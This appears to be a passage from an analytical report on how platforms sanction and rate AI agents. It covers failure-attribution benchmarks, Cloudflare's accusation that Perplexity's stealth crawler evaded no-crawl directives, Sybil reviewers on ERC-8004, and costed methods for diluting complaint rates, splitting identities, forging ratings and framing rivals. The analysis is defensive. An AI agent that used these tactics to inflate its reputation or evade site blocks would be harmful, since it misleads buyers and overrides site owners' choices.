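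Telling the model more about its task is the easiest remedy, but evidence on it is mixed. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested system prompts whose instructions included treating quoted text as content to process, not as commands. The prompts mostly shifted a model's general leaning towards one answer and did less to help it tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Gligorić's team did improve models' ability to tell them apart, perhaps because they also supplied examples and worked on a narrower question.

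### Finding the culprit in a group of agents

Attribution is even harder when several agents work on one job, since each builds on what the others produced. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang (2025) and colleagues studied the related problem of finding the agent that made a task fail. They gave language models the logs of 184 failed runs and asked them to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Human experts were unsure about 15–30% of the labels. OpenAI's policy check also flagged one of the test prompts, although the prompt only asked about other agents' mistakes.

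Later work improved on these figures, but accuracy stayed low. *DoVer* (2025) reran the benchmark with numbered steps and clearer guidance, and step accuracy was about 20% with GPT-5. Much of the difficulty comes from missing records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in at least 21% of the original cases, nobody could reliably determine responsibility from the agents' outputs alone. It introduced a new set of 220 failures with complete records, including everything each agent had received. With outputs only, its method identified the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. With the full record, these figures rose to 65.9% and 30.3%, and rerunning the system from suspect points raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

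A provider deciding on a ban rarely has the full record. It has the requests and answers that passed through its own models, but not the shop's mailbox or the conversations between agents that run on another company's model.

Many failures may also have no single culprit. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently annotated 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by just one. Models did far better than chance when scored on whether they ranked the experts' suspects in a sensible order. The researchers conclude that the earlier tests, not the models, were mostly at fault. A ranked list of suspects is useful to a programmer fixing a bug. But a platform has to choose a particular agent to suspend, and if it chose the top one on the list,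 it would often suspend an agent that two out of three experts would not have blamed.

Good scores can also mislead. *Who&When Pro*, a successor benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, gets its answer key by planting an error in a successful run, so the source of the failure is known. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs and found that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in all but one. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, whatever it said, was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Current models that had not trained on the answers (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3) scored between 56% and 59%. Smaller models that had trained on them scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. A platform that trained a blame-assigning model on staged offences could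 likewise end up with one that detects signs of the staging rather than the offence.

Xu and Gao also examined a benchmark called Aegis, where the task is to name the whole set of faulty agents. With partial credit, accusing every agent scored 49.2%, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, accusing every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. An account-wide ban also treats every agent as guilty, and it will look effective to a provider that counts only the offenders it removed.

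These experiments involved failed tasks rather than abuse, so their figures don't measure how often agents are wrongly suspended. But they suggest that a provider should be wary of letting a model pick the agent at fault from logs and then suspending that agent without a further check.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Companies disagree about attribution as well. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 4, 2025), Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawling by changing the name its software gave to websites and the networks it came from. Some sites had blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers through their instructions to bots and firewall rules. Cloudflare said Perplexity then fetched pages with a crawler that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of the post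 (2025), Cloudflare put this hidden traffic at 3–6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, on top of 20–25 million declared requests. Cloudflare identified the hidden crawler through machine learning and network signals.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and introduced measures to block the hidden crawler. According to *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, thevergetoday's copy of a story from The Verge, Perplexity replied that the 3–6 million daily requests Cloudflare had attributed to it were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers for agents to use. Perplexity said it used the service only occasionally. It also argued that its agents are not crawlers in the usual sense, because they fetch a page only when a user asks for something specific.

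Neither company's statement settles who sent the requests. A pattern that leads back to BrowserBase doesn't identify the customer behind it. Perplexity also concedes, with the word "occasionally", that some of BrowserBase's traffic was its own. BrowserBase's customer records could have shown how much. Even if Perplexity is right about the volume, that would not answer the separate charge that it fetched pages from sites that had refused it. Its argument about user requests is about what a site owner may forbid and has no bearing on who sent the traffic.

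### Putting the right name on the text

If Perplexity had signed all its requests, websites could have recognised them even when they came through a rented browser, which would have helped with part of this dispute. But a missing signature doesn't prove that a company didn't send a request, because a company that wants to hide its crawler won't sign. A site gains most from signatures if it treats unsigned automated traffic as anonymous instead of guessing who sent it.

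For the arson threat, the provider needs to know who wrote the text as well as who sent the request. The shop's agent could put the customer's address and the time the message arrived in a separate label, and the summarising agent could pass the label along. The label must sit outside the message because a sender can type anything in the message itself, and the findings on quotation marks suggest that punctuation is a poor signal anyway. The label should also be hard to forge. Email already has ways to check the domain a message came from, and an agent could sign the label and the original text together. The signature no longer matches once an agent shortens or translates the text, so that agent has to keep the original with its own version.

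Another remedy is to penalise a single user of a service. OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier, a string that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises scrambling the username or email address with a one-way function, called a hash, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can send a session ID. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says safety identifiers make it less likely that one user's misuse will disrupt a whole organisation. Vercel, a hosting company whose gateway passes requests to several model providers, offers the same feature for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

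Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a high-confidence violation completely blocks a user's identifier from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock one. Developers must also stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An organisation with repeated violations can still lose all its access. This rule is needed because a dishonest developer could create a new identifier for every request. The page gives risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity as the current ground for these blocks, so it is unclear whether an identifier would have helped with a child-safety flag like jungwuk's.

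End-user identifiers work well when the end user is also the author. If the Minecraft translation tool had sent each player's identifier and OpenAI had acted on it, the block would have applied to the malicious player. Identifiers work badly for the arson threat because the end user is the shop, so the block would punish the person who received the threat. If a moderation bot sends the identifier of the person whose message it is checking, the worst offenders' identifiers are soon blocked and the bot can no longer check what they write. Its developer would need a fallback, such as holding those messages for a person to read.

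### Relaying as an excuse

If platforms exempted agents that only pass content on, offenders would claim they were only passing it on. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can mention words to veil their meaning, and that their fix might let through harmful content in the form of counterspeech. Someone who wants a dangerous text in French could ask an agent to translate it and claim that a stranger wrote it.

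The provider can refuse to produce a harmful translation, no matter who wrote the original, without having to believe the excuse. It can also leave the account alone, since closing an account by mistake can stop a business, while refusing one request by mistake is only a nuisance. The kind of processing also matters. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts it as an error when a model refuses to translate a harmful question or judge its sentiment. It doesn't count rephrasing as a harmless task, because a request to rephrase can itself be a harmful instruction. Some translations probably shouldn't count as harmless either, such as one that puts working instructions for a weapon into a language the requester can read.

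An agent that passes on content also keeps its own duties. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to the last point where someone responsible for catching the error could have done so. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it through, the checker is responsible. By the same reasoning, a moderation bot is at fault for approving a threat but not for reading one, and an email agent that nobody asked to screen messages is not at fault for delivering a threat.

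A provider should investigate when an operator says its agent only relayed the content, and should expect the operator to have kept the original message, its source and the time it arrived. Honest operators can keep such records with little effort. An offender can fake them, but has to do so before the content is flagged and keep them consistent across every request, and a supposed stranger who only ever writes to one bot would look suspicious. Some offenders would still gain time this way, which is a serious problem where a single success does lasting harm and a small one for insults or spam. The excuse also weakens with repetition. Once a provider has told an operator which outside sender keeps causing violations, the operator can block that sender, and the provider can fairly penalise an operator who doesn't.

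## How do fake identities defeat a reputation score?

A dishonest owner with a deservedly bad record can't delete the complaints, but can often bury them or spread them so thinly that they don't trigger any rule. Both methods work best for someone who controls many accounts.

### Dilution

Adding harmless events lowers a rate-based score even if the agent behaves no better. Suppose an agent has x bad events among n, and the platform suspends agents whose rate is above a threshold t. If the owner adds m harmless events, the rate becomes x / (n + m), and the agent is safe once

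m ≥ x / t − n

An agent with 30 complaints in 2,000 interactions has a complaint rate of 1.5%. To reach 0.5%, its owner needs 30 / 0.005 − 2,000 = 4,000 staged interactions. At one cent each, that costs $40. The owner can play both buyer and seller, and so loses only the fee on each staged sale. Four thousand sales to one customer would look odd, so a careful owner would invent 400 customers who buy ten times each. Some card merchants also pad their transaction counts to lower their complaint rates.

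Once an agent is at the threshold t, it needs another 1 / t harmless events to offset each new complaint. At a threshold of 0.5%, that is 200 events, which cost $2. A fraudster who takes $20 from each victim can easily afford that. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would raise the cost to $10 per complaint, but a single complaint would then put any agent with fewer than 1,000 interactions over the limit, and most of those agents are probably honest.

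The Beta score is no harder to dilute. In the same example, it rises from 0.985 to 0.995. Adding a forgetting factor makes dilution easier, because each staged event also reduces the weight of the old complaints. If each new event reduced the weight of earlier ones by 0.1%, and the 30 complaints were spread evenly over the record, about 1,000 staged events would have the same effect as 4,000 without forgetting.

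Platforms can keep the formula secret, as ClawHub does with its measure of abuse pressure. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, lists secrecy among the makeshift protections that many reputation systems depend on, and compares the situation to cryptography before it had a theory. An owner who doesn't know the threshold can still aim for a very low rate. Getting the rate in the example down to 0.1% would take 28,000 staged interactions, or $280, which is still cheap for a profitable fraud.

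### Splitting

Rate rules usually need a minimum volume because a single complaint sharply raises the rate on a short record. An offender can stay below that minimum by dividing the abuse among many identities. Suppose a platform judges an agent only after 100 interactions. The offender with 30 complaints in 2,000 interactions could run 25 identities with 80 interactions each. Each identity would have one or two complaints and a rate of at least 1.25%, which is over the 0.5% limit, but the platform would judge none of them. Spammers similarly spread their mail over many addresses.

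Dropping the minimum would punish honest newcomers. If honest agents draw complaints on 0.2% of their interactions, about 15% of them will get at least one complaint in their first 80. One complaint in 80 is over the limit, so the rule would suspend that 15%.

Splitting a business across many identities also makes each suspension less damaging. An offender who divides the business evenly among 25 identities loses only 4% of it when one is suspended, and can replace that identity under a new name. The platform therefore has to work out which accounts have the same owner from shared payment details, devices or network addresses. These clues are weak, and agents have been wrongly linked to strangers because they shared a data centre's addresses.

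### 155,000 ratings of AI agents

Owners can also review their own agents from other accounts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is on ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering and rating agents. The study covers every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the standard's launch there in January and February 2026 to May 13, 2026. Most of the 173,473 registered agents are little more than reserved names. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one listed service.

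The standard's software enforces one rule against self-promotion, which bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. Owners can get around this by rating the agent from a new wallet. But the new wallet needs coins to pay network fees, and the transfer that supplies them is public.

Xiong and colleagues used that transfer to test for Sybil reviewers. They traced each reviewer to the address that first sent it coins, then to the address that first funded that one, and so on back to a root. They treated reviewers with the same root as one suspected group, even across different blockchains. They left out funders that were smart contracts rather than ordinary accounts, because they considered those infrastructure.

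| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings without evidence of any interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
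| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

On BNB Smart Chain the flagged reviewers amount to 45 accounts, which wrote 96% of all ratings there.

The test can flag honest wallets and miss fake ones, and Xiong and colleagues report no false positive rate for it. Two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could share a first funder, as could the ten wallets of an honest monitoring company that posts reports on whether agents are online. An attacker could avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source. The flagged shares are therefore better read as the amount of suspicious activity than as a count of cheats.

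The reviewers' behaviour still supports the general finding. One Ethereum group of nine reviewers wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were a perfect 100. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 wallets to a single operator. The main test had missed these wallets because a contract funded them. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then never made another transaction, which is hard to explain as honest reviewing.

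Flagged ratings sometimes lower an agent's score. Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ratings for agents that had both flagged and unflagged ones. The flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. On Base they made almost no difference (0.2 points). One BNB group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, 73% of them exactly 70, which looks more like automatic filler than an attempt to raise or lower scores.

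Reviewers on Base rated almost every agent, including thousands that had never published a registration file, so an agent whose ratings are all flagged may not have arranged any of them. A marketplace that suspended such an agent for fake reviews would repeat the mistake of the providers that blamed a moderation bot for the messages it read.

Few ratings come with any sign that the reviewer had used the agent. The standard lets a reviewer attach proof of payment or a link to a task, but about 99% or more of ratings include neither. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses. x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The other reviewers may have used a free service or paid in some other way, so the missing payment doesn't prove that a review is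 fake. An attached proof doesn't show that a review is genuine either, because nobody verifies it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment and the same share of those that claimed nothing.

The costs in the table are low because the median agent needs only one more perfect rating to reach 90, and that rating costs only the network fee. On Base, the median agent with a traceable payment had taken in 70 cents, 259 times the cost of the manipulation. That ratio is alarming, but the sums are tiny, and Xiong and colleagues leave open whether anyone lost money because of a false score. The risk will grow if buyers start to rely on these scores for larger payments.

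### Why one rating can move an average anywhere

The registry's built-in summary is a plain mean, and the value of a rating can be almost any number up to 10^38, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of M, one more rating v changes the mean to (n × M + v) / (n + 1). Setting this equal to a target T and solving for v gives

v = (n + 1) × T − n × M

The agent with ratings of 100, 100, 90 and 30 has a mean of 80. An attacker can raise it to 95 with a single rating of 5 × 95 − 4 × 80 = 155. The same method can lower a rival's score. A long record gives little protection, because the attacker only has to submit a more extreme number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero.

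Even without an attacker, the mean can be meaningless. ERC-8004 deliberately lets developers use the value field for anything, with tags to label what each number measures. Base had 764 values above 100, averaging 1,608, and 730 of them recorded revenues. If an agent with four ratings of 80 also had a revenue entry of 1,608, its mean score would be about 386. Filtering by tag helps only partly. Reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for both a five-point and a hundred-point scale, so a 4 could mean nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

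The standard warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and its summary function won't run until the caller lists which reviewers to count. The designers expected other services to rate the reviewers and supply such lists, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet. A buyer's agent dealing with a seller for the first time therefore has no list to enter.

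An obvious repair is to clamp values, so that the registry treats anything above 100 as 100 and anything below 0 as 0. One absurd rating can then no longer decide the result, and the attacker has to send several maximal ratings. The number needed is

k ≥ n × (T − M) / (100 − T)

The agent with four ratings and a mean of 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The formula is equivalent to the dilution formula. If every harmless event counts as a rating of 100 and every complaint as 0, the agent with 30 complaints in 2,000 interactions has a mean of 98.5 and needs 4,000 perfect ratings to reach 99.5, as before.

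Clamping therefore makes an attack cost more as an agent's record grows, which helps established agents but does little for those with short records. Xiong and colleagues looked at tags that behave like 100-point ratings and found that, with five or fewer maximal ratings, 68–88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, could reach 90 and more than 60% could reach 95.

Using the median instead of the mean has a similar effect. An attacker then needs about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. But the average rated agent on Base has only 4.3 ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, five fake ones are enough to control its median, and they cost less than two cents in total.

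### Six recommendations

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

1. Define one test of whether an agent is live, hide the agents that fail it from search, and give them no reputation.
2. Create a registry of tags that fixes each tag's unit, range and direction, have the software enforce the range, and reserve one tag for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain mean with a median or trimmed mean, clamp the values, and limit how much any one reviewer counts. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Scores should also carry more weight when more reviewers can show evidence of a purchase.
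4. Require each rating to refer to an interaction that others can check, such as a settled payment. Until that is practical, the registry should at least report how many ratings have such evidence and how many don't.
5. Make influence cost more as the stakes rise, either through a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute or by weighting ratings by the amount paid.
6. Provide a default Sybil filter that groups reviewers by funding source or verified identity and limits the influence of each group. The ban on rating one's own agent should cover every wallet in the owner's group.

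They did not build or test any of these fixes. The tag registry and the better averages seem worth adopting whatever else is done, because they would remove the nonsense scores with almost no burden on honest users. They would not stop an attacker with many wallets.

An owner can meet the requirement for a checkable payment by paying their own agent from a new wallet, then rate the agent and send the money back. A fake rating on Base would then cost perhaps two cents instead of a quarter of a cent. Weighting ratings by the amount paid has the same weakness, because paying oneself $1,000 costs little more than paying oneself one cent. Deposits do put money at risk, but someone has to judge the disputes, and honest reviewers may stop leaving reviews because they gain nothing from them.

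The defense against fake identities would then depend mostly on the Sybil filter, which would itself be an automated sanction. If it used the shared-funder test, it would discount honest people who happened to buy their first coins at the same place, and they would have no obvious way to appeal.

### Can anyone tell the identities apart?

Reputation filters depend on distinguishing one party with many accounts from many parties with one account each. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that introduced the term, that this is practically impossible in a large system without a trusted authority.

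Douceur assumed that participants know one another only through messages and that nobody vouches for who is behind an identity. In other respects the model favours the defenders. Every message arrives, and attackers can't break encryption. Even so, the only direct way for two identities to prove that they are different is to do something together that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer needs for one. The proof builds on this in four steps:

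- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 50 participants, because a test that the weakest can pass once, the attacker can pass 50 times.
- Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can use the same computer again for each new identity, without limit.
- Vouching doesn't help. If the system accepts any identity that q accepted ones vouch for, then q colluding attackers, or fewer with enough resources, can vouch for as many fakes as they like.
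- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can present several identities by showing a different one to each group.

Without an authority, a system can keep fakes out only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at once, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at scale.

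The result fits ERC-8004 well, since ERC-8004 is an example of what *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls an open environment, in which agents meet on public infrastructure with no central governing authority. A registration fee is a weak version of Douceur's test, because an attacker with 50 times the money can buy 50 times as many identities. The fee still makes each identity cost money, which may be enough to stop abuse that earns very little.

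The result does not apply to marketplaces that check passports or company registrations, because they act as the authority. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost and stolen identities. For an agent that sells answers at a cent each, the check may cost more than the agent will ever earn.

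In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) asked whether a platform that can't tell identities apart could still calculate scores so that nobody gains by adding fakes. They modelled the system as a fixed network, with identities as nodes and their dealings with one another as links, and proved that no symmetric reputation function prevents people from gaining this way. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if scores stay the same when the nodes swap labels, so that only the pattern of links counts.

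An attacker can create enough fake identities to copy an entire network, link for link, including its best-rated member. A symmetric score, which depends only on the pattern of links, must rate the copy of that member as highly as the original. The only symmetric score that gives the attacker no advantage is one that rates everyone the same, which is useless. Mean ratings, complaint rates and sales counts are all symmetric, so a better formula alone can't protect them.

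The proof doesn't cover scores calculated from a particular viewpoint. If each buyer's scores start from that buyer's own position in the network, a replica with no link to the buyer gets nothing. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such scores, based on paths and flows through the network, do resist fake identities. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a later voting system that builds on the idea by using flows through a network of trust to limit fake votes. The limit depends on how many links the attacker has to honest users, and creating more fake accounts doesn't raise it.

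### Anduin: ratings that start from one's own purchases

Researchers at Circle, the company that issues USDC, have applied this approach to agents. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by following payments outwards from providers that the buyer has already paid. The method needs no reviews and no change to the payment system, since the payments are already public. The data cover 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains over 157 days. The median payment was one cent.

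Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4 and wants to rate a summarising service that it has never used. Two other customers have paid both services.

| | Paid to the translation service | Paid to the summarising service |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | $4 | nothing yet |
| Customer 1 | $8 | $8 |
| Customer 2 | $1 | $1 |

Each payment is like a pipe that can carry as much water as the dollars paid. Water flows from the buyer through the translation service, then through the two customers, to the summarising service. The basic rating is the maximum flow, the largest amount that can get through. The customers' pipes could carry $9 between them, but only $4 can leave the buyer, so the rating is 4.

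Ramji and colleagues prefer an amplified version, which widens the buyer's pipe when more customers have used both services, because several customers making the same choice is better evidence than one. With two such customers, the pipe carries $8 and the rating rises to 8.

An attacker who owns a fake summariser could create 1,000 fake customers and have each pay it $8. A ranking by sales would put the fake first, and the attacker would lose only the fees. In Anduin the fake would get a rating of zero, because none of its customers has paid the translation service and so no payments link it to the buyer. To create that link, the fake customers have to pay the translation service real money, which it keeps. If they pay it $2 in total, the fake's rating can't exceed 2, however many fake customers there are. Overtaking the honest summariser's rating of 8 would therefore cost more than $8. Ramji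 and colleagues prove this limit for all the versions of the rating they tested.

They then calculated what an attacker would have to spend to rank first for 813 real buyers at once. With the amplified rating, the attacker would have to spend $8,259, or 20% of the $41,331 those buyers had spent over 90 days. With a simpler rule, which counts how many customers of the buyer's known providers have also paid the new provider, the attacker would have to spend only $358.

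The 20% figure applies only to reaching first place for every buyer. An attacker would need $1,145, or 2.8%, to reach the top ten. Reaching first place for only the biggest spender would cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. An agent is therefore much better protected if it always takes the top result than if it picks from a longer list.

To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues hid the payments made after June 21, 2026 and checked how highly each rating ranked the provider that the buyer went on to try. Candidate lists averaged 381 providers, so a random guess would be right about once in 400 tries. The amplified rating put the right provider first for 22.8% of buyers, or 23.6% when payments were weighted differently. Ranking by number of customers did so for 3.7%. The simpler rule that costs $358 to beat was right for 23.2%, so Anduin's advantage over that rule is its resistance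 to manipulation, not its accuracy.

The basic rating is the safest version because no attacker can push it above what the buyer has spent, but it was right for only 4.8% of buyers. It gave so many providers the same score that 78% of buyers saw ties.

The test measures whether the rating predicts a purchase, which doesn't show that the provider is good. Just over half of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, and a provider that cheated every customer once would still gain a link from each of them. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a customer paid, which gives more weight to customers who return. This raised accuracy to 25.5%. They left it out of the main calculation of attack costs because waiting a day has no price in dollars, although the wait might deter an attacker better than a fee.

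The 813 buyers are also a small and unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and the 813 are those among them whose first new provider already had at least two customers. The result shows how well the rating works for returning customers who try an established provider.

### What Anduin leaves open

A buyer with no history has no starting point, so Ramji and colleagues suggest beginning with a list of approved providers. A new provider has no rating until someone who shares a provider with the buyer pays it, so honest newcomers must find their first customers elsewhere. If most agents bought only from rated providers, a missing rating would hurt almost as much as a bad one. When several agents pay from one wallet, Anduin treats them as one customer with a confused mix of interests.

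The proof also limits each fake provider's rating only separately. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues showed in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that maximum-flow scores in general have this gap. No single fake identity can score higher than the attacker, but a hundred can each score nearly as much, and their combined gain has no limit. In Anduin, the fake customers who have paid the translation service could then pay 25 fake summarisers instead of one, and the additional payments would cost only fees. If a marketplace suspended one fake summariser, the others would already have their ratings.

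The most important assumption is that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. If the buyer has ever paid the attacker's own service, the fake customers can pay that service too, and the attacker gets the money back. With the basic rating, the damage is limited to what the buyer spent there. The amplified rating removes that limit, because each customer the two services share can raise it further. If the buyer once spent $1 at the attacker's service, each fake customer could add up to $1 to the fake summariser's rating at the cost of two network fees, or about 3.4 cents at the average fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues used. An attacker could get those first payments by running a cheap, good service for a few months.

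## How can a rival get an innocent agent suspended?

A rival can often frame a competitor without breaking into anything, because automated sanctions depend on recorded evidence and outsiders supply much of it. For example, a rival can lower an honest agent's score with the same kind of fake customers that dishonest agents use to raise their own.

No public case appears to show a rival getting an innocent AI agent suspended. The direct evidence on agents is a marketplace rule that would have made this easy, plus lab experiments that provoked false alarms in AI filters. The accounts of rivals shutting down a business come from Amazon, where the victims were human sellers, so they apply to agents only by analogy. The lack of cases is weak evidence that framing is rare, because a suspended owner often can't tell who complained, and the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed in early 2026 aren't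 broken down by cause.

### What a rival can corrupt

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, catalogued attacks on reputation systems in *Reputation-based Systems* (2007). The paper gives established names for some framing attacks, but its list of fifteen threats omits two of the four kinds in the table.

| Corrupted evidence | What the rival does | What the platform records | ENISA's name |
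|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and ratings | Files false complaints or low ratings | Unhappy customers | Bad-mouthing |
| The target's own traffic | Sends the target text that a filter will flag | Violations in the target's requests | None |
| Identity | Misbehaves under the target's name | Misconduct by the target | Impersonation |
| Signs of popularity | Buys fake praise or downloads for the target | Cheating by the target | None |

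The simplest method is bad-mouthing, in which several people agree to leave negative feedback about a victim, or one person does so from several accounts. ENISA calls a campaign "denial of reputation" when it uses false reports or a stolen identity to make others stop dealing with the victim, and "extortion" when the attacker demands something in return for stopping the campaign or cleaning up the record. In 2007 ENISA considered the countermeasures to denial of reputation poorly developed.

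Hostile input is the deliberate version of the accidents that happen to moderation bots and translation tools. It is harder to contest than a false complaint because the log is genuine. A reviewer who looks up the request will find the text that the filter flagged, and only the agent's operator has the original message that shows where that text came from.

A rival can ruin an agent's reputation by impersonating it, without touching the agent itself. ENISA notes that an impostor may want to profit from the victim's good reputation or to defame the victim, and that well-regarded identities are the most likely targets. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) raised the problem for the OpenClaw marketplace. Scope squatting means registering a publisher name that users will mistake for somebody else's. Squatters usually want people to install something, and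 harm the real owner's reputation as a side effect, but a rival could use the same trick to cause that harm deliberately. OpenClaw staff can transfer or quarantine a name after reviewing proof of who should hold it. Separately, OpenClaw lets people report a listing for impersonation, so a rival could accuse the real owner of being the impostor.

A rival can get an innocent agent suspended by buying it fake praise or downloads, if the platform punishes agents for them. ENISA calls fake praise ballot stuffing and treats the person praised as the one who gains. But The Verge reported in 2018 on Amazon sellers who framed rivals, and one method was buying five-star reviews for them. OpenClaw prohibits paid engagement and downloads from fake accounts, but a burst of fake downloads looks the same whether the publisher or a rival paid for it. Fake ratings on ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard, raise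 the same doubt, since many of the agents that received them probably hadn't asked for them. If a marketplace deletes fake praise without punishing the recipient, rivals have no reason to buy it, but dishonest owners lose little by trying to buy it for their own agents.

### ClawHub's four-report rule

ClawHub adopted its reporting rule in a hurry to deal with malicious skills. In early 2026 Koi Security audited 2,857 skills in the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Of these, 335 told users to install a supposed prerequisite that led to Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, responded by letting users report skills.

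According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), the marketplace's documentation as of February 2, ClawHub automatically hid any skill reported by more than 3 different users, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. Four accounts reporting the same skills could therefore hide 20 skills at once. Hiding all 2,857 audited skills would have taken 572 accounts.

The documentation lists several checks on abuse:

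- Reporters had to sign in. A publisher also needed a GitHub account at least one week old, but the documentation did not extend that condition to reporters.
- Reporters had to give a reason, and ClawHub recorded it.
- Moderators could look at hidden skills and restore them.
- Users who abused the report feature risked a ban.

Only the account requirement and the limit of 20 reports per person could stop a false campaign before the skills disappeared. The other checks came afterwards, and how well they worked depended on how soon a moderator looked. The limit also held back honest users. Hiding the 341 malicious skills took 1,364 reports, which would have required at least 69 people.

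The threshold was the same for every skill, however many people used it. If one user in 5,000 reports a harmless skill by mistake, a skill with 20,000 users will collect about four reports and disappear even if nobody attacks it. A rule based on reports per user would avoid this, but an owner could lower the rate with fake installs.

There is a fair case for hiding a reported skill before checking it. A publisher whose skill is wrongly hidden loses some users for a few days, while a malicious skill left in place can empty somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. With 12% of the catalogue malicious, four honest reports were probably right more often than not. The rule was weak because four hostile reports could also hide a skill.

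Nobody appears to have documented any abuse of the rule, and it may no longer apply. OpenClaw's current moderation page doesn't mention the threshold of 3 reports. Its usage policy lists user reports as one of several inputs, along with automated checks and staff review, and states that a signal "does not prove abuse by itself". The staff guide that Tessl hosts has no separate command for hiding a skill, so to hide a reported skill, staff have to resolve the report and choose hiding as the action. This suggests that a person now decides whether to hide a skill, but it doesn't prove that OpenClaw removed the automatic count from its software.

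ClawHub checks publishers for abuse pressure every day using an unpublished formula, and this check could have a similar weakness. If the formula counts user reports or download patterns, a rival could put a publisher's whole account at risk instead of one listing. The publisher couldn't comply with an automatic warning, because someone else would be producing the signals.

### Why one bad rating outweighs several good ones

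A rival can also attack an agent's score instead of its listing. When the suspension threshold is near the top of the scale, one zero lowers an agent's mean much more than one perfect rating raises it. Suppose a marketplace rates agents from 0 to 100 and suspends those whose mean falls below 90. If an agent with 10 ratings and a mean of 95 receives one zero, its mean drops to 950 / 11 = 86.4, and the marketplace suspends it. An agent with 10 ratings and a mean of 85, also five points from the threshold, would need five perfect ratings to reach (850 + 500) / 15 = 90.

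The difference arises because a zero lies 90 points below the threshold while a perfect rating lies only 10 points above it. If M is the mean of n ratings and T is the threshold, the number of zeros a rival needs is

k > n × (M − T) / T

When ratings are clamped, k perfect ratings lift an agent to the threshold if k ≥ n × (T − M) / (100 − T).

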